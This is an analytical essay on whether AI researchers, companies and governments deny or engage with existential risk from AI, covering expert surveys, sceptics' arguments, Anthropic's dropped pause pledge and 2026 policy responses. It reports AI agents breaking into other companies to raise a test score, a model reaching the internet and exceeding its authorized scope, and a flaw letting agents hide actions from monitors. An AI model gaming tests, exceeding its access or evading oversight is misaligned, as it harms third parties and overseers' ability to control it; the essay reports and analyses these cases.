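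AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people invited by mistake. Respondents to one question estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

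The median had doubled from 5 per cent in 2023. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered this question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly think that experts agree.

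Nine in ten of the researchers did not reply to AI Impacts' survey invitation in 2024, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, complaining that people underestimate it because of misunderstandings. Even if worried researchers were keener to answer, about 760 published researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some safety researchers have since given stark warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

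The answers also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. These should happen at about the same time, because an occupation consists of tasks. But the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. If a change of phrasing can move a forecast by 56 years, the 10 per cent figure for catastrophe is probably not very firm either. A researcher who rejects that figure is disputing his colleagues' guesses rather than a measurement.

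Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because somebody can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

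When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of researchers chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. If the same people had answered both this question and the one about extinction, at least 17 per cent would have put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more without choosing a slower pace. That resembles implicatory denial, but some of them may expect AI to cure diseases sooner without a slowdown, or fear that only careful developers would slow down. They may also prefer another remedy, such as more research on AI safety, which 72 per cent of respondents wanted.

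### Whether sceptics know the argument

Field wanted to know why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Although his paper's title mentions P(doom), he didn't report anyone's estimate of it.

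| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
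| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The first and third shares in the table add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated. These views are consistent if they believe that the danger is real and that some of their colleagues exaggerate it.

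Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. They also knew less about safety research. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, but 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

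Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. In Cohen's terms, such sceptics would be ignorant rather than in denial. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Safety researchers may produce much of this correlation, because they know the terms and worry about the danger. Some people may also have found the argument implausible and so seen no reason to learn its vocabulary.

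Field also had each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None changed opinions much, and he found no significant difference between their effects. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the warnings should have had some effect. However, one short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

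### "Smarter than a house cat"

LeCun's best-known objection is that current methods won't produce anything powerful enough to escape human control. In May 2024 he wrote that before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than us, we need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Language models learn mostly from text, so in his view they understand the physical world less well than a cat does and are worse at planning. He does expect machines to match people eventually, but with different designs that could have limits on their behavior built in. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to develop such designs.

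Many researchers agree with him that current methods fall short. Only 27 per cent of Field's respondents thought existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Slightly more than half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were enough. But 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, under a looser definition than Field's. The poll was small, so its figures are only a rough guide.

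Events since 2024 have made LeCun's comparison less reassuring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), AI systems have helped answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in of summer 2026. LeCun can reply that neither required understanding the physical world. If so, the break-in shows that a system can do damage without that understanding.

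Evidence that AI can improve itself is also open to interpretation. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman discusses programs that can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. He argues that such results do not by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, which would slow progress. But people who fear a catastrophe only need to show that the acceleration is likely enough to prepare for, even if it hasn't begun.

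LeCun's objection resembles literal denial because he rejects the claim that dangerously capable systems are coming soon. But he gives technical reasons for his forecast and has staked the latest part of his career on it. A language model that learned to plan well in unfamiliar physical surroundings would be evidence against that forecast. If that happened and he then named another ability such models lacked, it would be fairer to ask whether he was avoiding the conclusion.

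His other argument doesn't depend on current methods failing. He says good AI systems will defend us against bad ones, just as people have developed countermeasures to each new technology throughout history. Yampolskiy replies that people learned to defend computers by recovering from attacks, which they couldn't do after extinction. Much therefore depends on whether the first serious failure would be small enough to survive. The 2026 break-in was small enough, which is mildly encouraging, but the agents involved were much less capable than the systems Yampolskiy fears.

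### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They wrote that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that people invent such technologies quickly but take decades to reorganize their work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings. Hospitals and banks also have rules that stop them from handing important decisions to untested software.

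Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scenario in which a superintelligence suddenly seizes power. They argue that before anyone trusted an AI with something important, it would have to prove reliable at lesser tasks, where people would notice and correct dangerous behaviour. They also think people can control AI through audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security, not only by giving it the right goals.

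This view has some support. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that Portfolio mentions, expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, a large change that would still leave most work much as it is. The break-in fits the theory less well. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test inside the company, so caution by hospitals and banks couldn't have prevented it, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that better computer security might have.

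Calling AI "normal" has the form of interpretive denial, since it accepts what the systems do but places them in a less alarming category. Still, "AI as Normal Technology" sets reasonably clear expectations, describing in some detail what should happen if its view is right, including slow adoption and ample warning. Nor does it use the label to excuse inaction. It recommends making society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer defences and public institutions, which would help against several kinds of catastrophe.

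Other sceptics ask how an AI would kill everybody. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, insists that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her complaint has some merit, because humanity's survival would not refute a 10 per cent estimate of extinction. But a reassuring forecast of a 0.1 per cent chance is just as hard to refute, so both sides have to argue from claims they can test.

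Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, objects more specifically to one scenario, an artificial plague. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were easier, he says, designing drugs would be easier too. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replies that a much cleverer AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing accepts the usual meaning of extinction and disputes a factual claim about how it could happen. Even if he is right about viruses, he has addressed only one possible route to extinction.

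### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Some researchers object mainly to the attention the argument gets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She also called the threat very unlikely. In 2023 four AI researchers, led by Blake Richards, argued in the magazine *Noema* that an AI would depend on people for its electricity and hardware, and that fear of extinction could draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the military use of AI.

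The claim that extinction warnings are a distraction is closest to implicatory denial, because even someone who accepted the danger could use it to argue for working on something else. It resembles the excuse "it's worse elsewhere", which is valid only for people who are actually helping elsewhere. Many critics of the warnings do work on other problems. Timnit Gebru, for example, had studied bias in commercial AI for years before she criticized the warnings.

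In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments that bear on whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. The 10,800 participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

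These results count strongly against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about the other. They don't show how parliaments or newspapers respond. Committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so work on superintelligence could still leave less of both for facial recognition. Testing this would require records of hearings, budgets and newspaper space.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks at the reasons critics give for this wider kind of distraction. One is that talk of extinction encourages investment by making AI seem powerful. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. It argues that ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the alarm, and that more investment could fund work on present harms.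 One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want a second opinion, though the lack of evidence is fairly easy to check.

### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues' analysis of Lex Fridman's podcast gives some idea of what would settle these disputes. They traced each disagreement about existential risk back to its roots, the claims that would still divide the speakers if they agreed on everything else. On average, 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were current facts and 11 per cent were values. Facts made up 39 per cent of the claims in the arguments, so the speakers disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect from that share.

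The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that they saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Some added that AI need not have our drive to dominate, because engineers design it, whereas humans evolved. This last disagreement resembles the one between Field's two groups, one of which sees AI as a tool and the other as an agent.

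Two human reviewers checked a sample of the arguments that the language models had extracted and accepted almost all of them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and the reasons people state may not be the ones that persuaded them. The study therefore can't rule out denial, but most of the disagreements it found are ones that honest people can have.

### The case that some of it is denial

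The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, has argued that his colleagues often respond to the danger with poor arguments. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he sorts many of their replies under the headings "denial" and "deflection". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI won't either. Another, which Andrew Ng made famous, is that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that AI research is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

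He also recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against trusting experts who call something impossible, but the calculator argument is better evidence of denial, because Rutherford was probably just mistaken. A good computer scientist would hardly accept the calculator argument's reasoning in a paper on any other subject, and a person who lowers his standards for one welcome conclusion is doing roughly what Mele calls self-deception. But people say careless things in interviews, and one sceptic's weak reply doesn't weaken the arguments of Narayanan and Kapoor.

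Yampolskiy adds that researchers' salaries and reputations depend on AI, which gives them a reason to think it safe. He also says that most are experts in only one branch of AI, and are no more qualified to judge its safety than a software developer is to judge computer security. Both points may be true, but they also apply to the people who give warnings. Safety researchers' jobs depend on AI being dangerous, and few of them are experts in the other fields their warnings involve, such as virology.

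Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was more cautious. In a 2018 paper, "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", he compared doubts about superintelligence with the doubts that tobacco and oil companies had spread about science. He thought large AI companies might one day do the same to avoid regulation, and would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and they could quote many sincere sceptics. But he judged that the scepticism of his time was mostly honest debate. By his argument, a company could pay to spread an honest opinion, such as LeCun's, as part of a dishonest campaign.

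The most direct evidence comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. He had known the arguments about catastrophe for years, from students and from Russell's book, but only began to take them seriously in early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. In a blog post that August, he wrote that researchers, himself included, find it painful to consider that their work might be very destructive, and tend to brush the thought aside or look for reasoning that clears them of blame.

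Cohen would recognize this as a state between knowing and not knowing. But Bengio had also believed that human-level AI was decades away, and ChatGPT was a good reason to revise that estimate. A researcher with no feelings about his work might have changed his mind at the same moment. People who have changed their minds may also judge their old opinions harshly, as former believers often do. Bengio's testimony is good evidence that some leading researchers avoid the subject, but it doesn't show how much avoidance delayed his own change of mind. It shows even less about LeCun, who has discussed the danger in public for years.

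### The same charge in reverse

Critics also accuse people who warn about extinction of ignoring harms that are already happening. Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies, and has questioned the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to fearing it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use talk of existential risk to appear concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them to address the damage they do now. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

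This accusation fits Cohen's scheme better in one respect, because people can document present harms. If a facial recognition system has led to the arrest of an innocent man, there is a police record. Someone who accepts that the arrest happened but calls it trivial beside extinction disputes only its implications. He may be right about scale, since by the reckoning PauseAI uses, a 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths outweighs almost any present harm. But he could use the same calculation to excuse ignoring almost any other problem, and it does not help the arrested man.

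It is unclear how common this is among people who fear extinction. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were, as a group, more concerned about deepfakes, manipulation and inequality than about an AI with the wrong goals, even though half of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. This is some evidence that the two concerns coexist, as they did for the newspaper readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The fair test for a particular researcher, as for Gebru, is whether they do anything about the problem they say matters more, and whether they oppose measures against the other one. Some measures, such as independent testing before release, would help with both.

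## How AI companies and governments respond

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Their companies kept building more capable systems. These leaders are harder to classify in Cohen's scheme than researchers who doubt the danger, since they had publicly acknowledged it. If their response was denial at all, it was implicatory, because they accepted that AI might kill everyone but not that they should therefore stop building it.

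They also have more influence than Cohen's bystanders. One household in Bygdaby could do almost nothing about the climate, whereas only a few companies can build the most capable AI.

### The argument from competition

The companies' usual defence runs as follows:

1. Other companies and countries will build very capable AI whatever we do.
2. The world is safer with a careful developer at the front, who can work out safety methods, set an example and influence the rules.
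3. We are careful.
4. If we slowed down alone, we would lose our place at the front and the others would carry on.
5. So we should keep building and stay in front.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case for the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist, through what he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

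"Somebody else would do it anyway" is an old excuse. When an arms dealer uses it, it shows at most that his sale made no difference. The AI companies claim that their involvement makes things better, which would justify it if true, but is harder to establish.

The first premise is largely true, and the companies helped make it true. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021 for similar reasons. Each new careful company gave the others another competitor to keep up with. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Any company can assert the third premise, and its own staff are poorly placed to judge it.

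Amodei weakens the fourth premise in a footnote, where he says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to push the technology forward itself. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets for others is "woefully inadequate", so bringing other companies up to it isn't worth a faster race.

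Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. But companies that sincerely believed the argument above would be in an easier position. Suppose two companies care only about avoiding a catastrophe whose probability depends on what they both do. The figures are invented.

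| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 2% | 12% |
| We race | 12% | 10% |

If one company races, the other should race too, because that lowers the risk from 12 to 10 per cent. If one slows, the other should also slow, which makes the risk 2 per cent. Neither is tempted to cheat, so they only need a way to check on each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the companies also want something besides lower risk, such as the money from winning the race.

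The case for racing assumes that a company slowing alone would raise the risk from 10 to 12 per cent. If slowing alone would lower it to 8 per cent, because one fewer company in the race gives everybody more time, a company that cared only about safety should slow whatever the others do. Nobody has measured how slowing alone would change the risk.

Still, the table suggests how a sincere company would behave. It would accept real losses for the sake of safety, keep a promise to slow down once the conditions were met, and want rules that bound both it and its rivals. A company that was making excuses would find a new reason to carry on each time an old one no longer applied.

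### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

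Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the reason, which is again the fourth premise, at greater length. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

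| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

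The list leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. This is consistent with its argument, but it means that a single reckless competitor releases it from the second promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. They have a good case, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and a promise to stop is worth little if it lapses when stopping becomes difficult. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

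Anthropic can reply that it would be wrong to keep a promise that made the world less safe. It also changed the policy openly, before the situation it feared had arisen. Keeping the pledge on paper while persuading itself that each new model was harmless would have been much closer to denial. Instead, it committed to disclosing when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must approve.

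A company that calls its own work dangerous and explains why it is doing it anyway may be badly wrong, but it isn't hiding the implications. Anthropic's dropped pledge is better evidence about how reliable promises are than about denial, because the company changed the pledge before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

### What the pauses cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a test, according to Axios. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

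OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

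OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards.

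These decisions say little about whether the companies take extinction seriously, even though they were costly and no law appears to have required them. A company whose product breaks into other firms' computers has to worry about lawsuits and customers, and would probably have paused even if nobody there had heard the catastrophe argument. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company gave up sales over a fault it had found itself, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

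The pauses weaken the fourth premise. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for weeks and remained one of the two leading companies, so a company can slow down a little on its own. It is unclear whether it could do so for two years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explains why he opposed a pause in 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement. He writes that the models of the time were too weak to teach anybody much about controlling strong ones, and compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

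A person who responds to evidence would talk this way. But he also writes that a slower pace would give society time to deliberate, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 no matter how weak the models were.

### Asking for rules

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counts more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

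The letter was easy to sign because it didn't yet call for anyone to slow down. On the other hand, two sincere companies in an assurance game would have no way to check on each other.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

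Anthropic began to keep this promise about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

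Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, and the companies choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but concludes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". That seems fair, though having six outsiders work in the building is still much more scrutiny than most industries accept voluntarily.

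Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace development generally. He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A leading company can profit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so support for audits alone would prove little. The limit on self-improvement is harder to explain that way, because it would hold back whoever is ahead. But a chief executive risks little by supporting a law that no legislature is about to pass, so Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

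Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz proposes a simpler test, which is to ask whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. If not, competition isn't what keeps Anthropic building, and its case depends on the other two reasons. Amodei states both openly, but the claim that safe AI is possible needs an argument, and Mowshowitz says that Amodei merely asserts it.

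Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This fits the argument from competition, because a careful developer is of no use if care can't make AI safe. By that argument's first premise, though, other developers would carry on, and the catastrophe might happen anyway.

Financial interests make these statements harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a public share offering when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took the essay as marketing for the offering, while others thought pacing was far from enough. He sets motive aside and takes Amodei at his word, which is sensible because a self-interested proposal can still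 be good.

### "Misconfiguration"

Reports often attribute the year's incidents to misconfigured computer systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the model that reached the internet in September exploited a "misconfiguration". In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

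The word is accurate but incomplete, because such an incident needs both a gap in the defences and a system that goes through it. An open gate explains how a dog reached the street, but not why it bit the postman.

How much "misconfiguration" leaves out depends on what the system was told to do. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and an error gives it access to a real one, the error explains most of what happened. A configuration error explains much less of the July attack because, by Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

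Like "moderate physical pressure", the label "misconfiguration" affects what people expect. Someone who hears it will expect the trouble to end when an engineer corrects the setting. OpenAI evidently did not, since it cut its most advanced training off from the internet, extended its monitoring and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws. In November OpenAI wrote that the July incident had shown why isolating a model was not enough by itself.

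The Straits Times reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a further problem, a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this. It had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

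The companies' use of the word therefore does not justify describing their whole response as interpretive denial. Amodei warned against the related excuse that the July attack was one company's failure, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

A milder meaning can also spread unintentionally. Outlook India describes the July attack as an agent misbehaving in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* calls it an "experiment". Neither phrase shows that Hugging Face was the victim. OpenAI's name for the attack, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", may have misled both outlets.

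### The White House and official denial

The American government's response to AI risk in the autumn of 2026 fits Cohen's idea of official denial only in part.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord isn't a law, appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding".

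The accord described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) isn't literal denial. The passages reprinted there mention biological and chemical threats and models that hack into systems, and a government that thought these dangers were imaginary would have no reason to list them. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Someone who fears that laws passed in haste would be bad could support the accord in good faith.

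Trump's own remarks are closer to implicatory denial. Axios reported that in mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. That could be a reason for having no other guardrails if he had said what such a president would do when a company's model proved dangerous. He didn't, so nobody can check the claim, and the guardrail would lapse with the next election.

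Alberto reports that he also rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This applies the companies' argument from competition to countries, and it has the same weakness. It may justify racing against a China that is racing, but it gives no reason to refuse a slowdown that both countries could verify. China's leaders gave him little encouragement to accept one. Alberto reports that they dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", while the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Yet the White House had also taken steps that September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that it expected some.

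On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House explained that the new term captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Cohen's examples of official renaming make a thing sound milder, whereas this one makes AI sound more powerful. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for far more capable systems that they fear people couldn't control. If officials also use the word for the chatbot on a government website, warnings about superintelligence will be harder to understand, even if nobody intended that.

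The administration has not consistently played down the risk. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It is too early to know whether the administration commissioned the report to learn something or to put off a decision.

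Other American officials have asked the companies to coordinate. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". They thought that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and asked the companies to work together on it. Amodei says that some coordination of this kind is legally difficult and needs government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. But the accord that Trump signed makes every company responsible for its own technology. The companies are therefore waiting for a government that has left the job to them. Each side has a plausible reason for thinking that the other should go first, much as a witness to an emergency may assume that somebody else has called the police.
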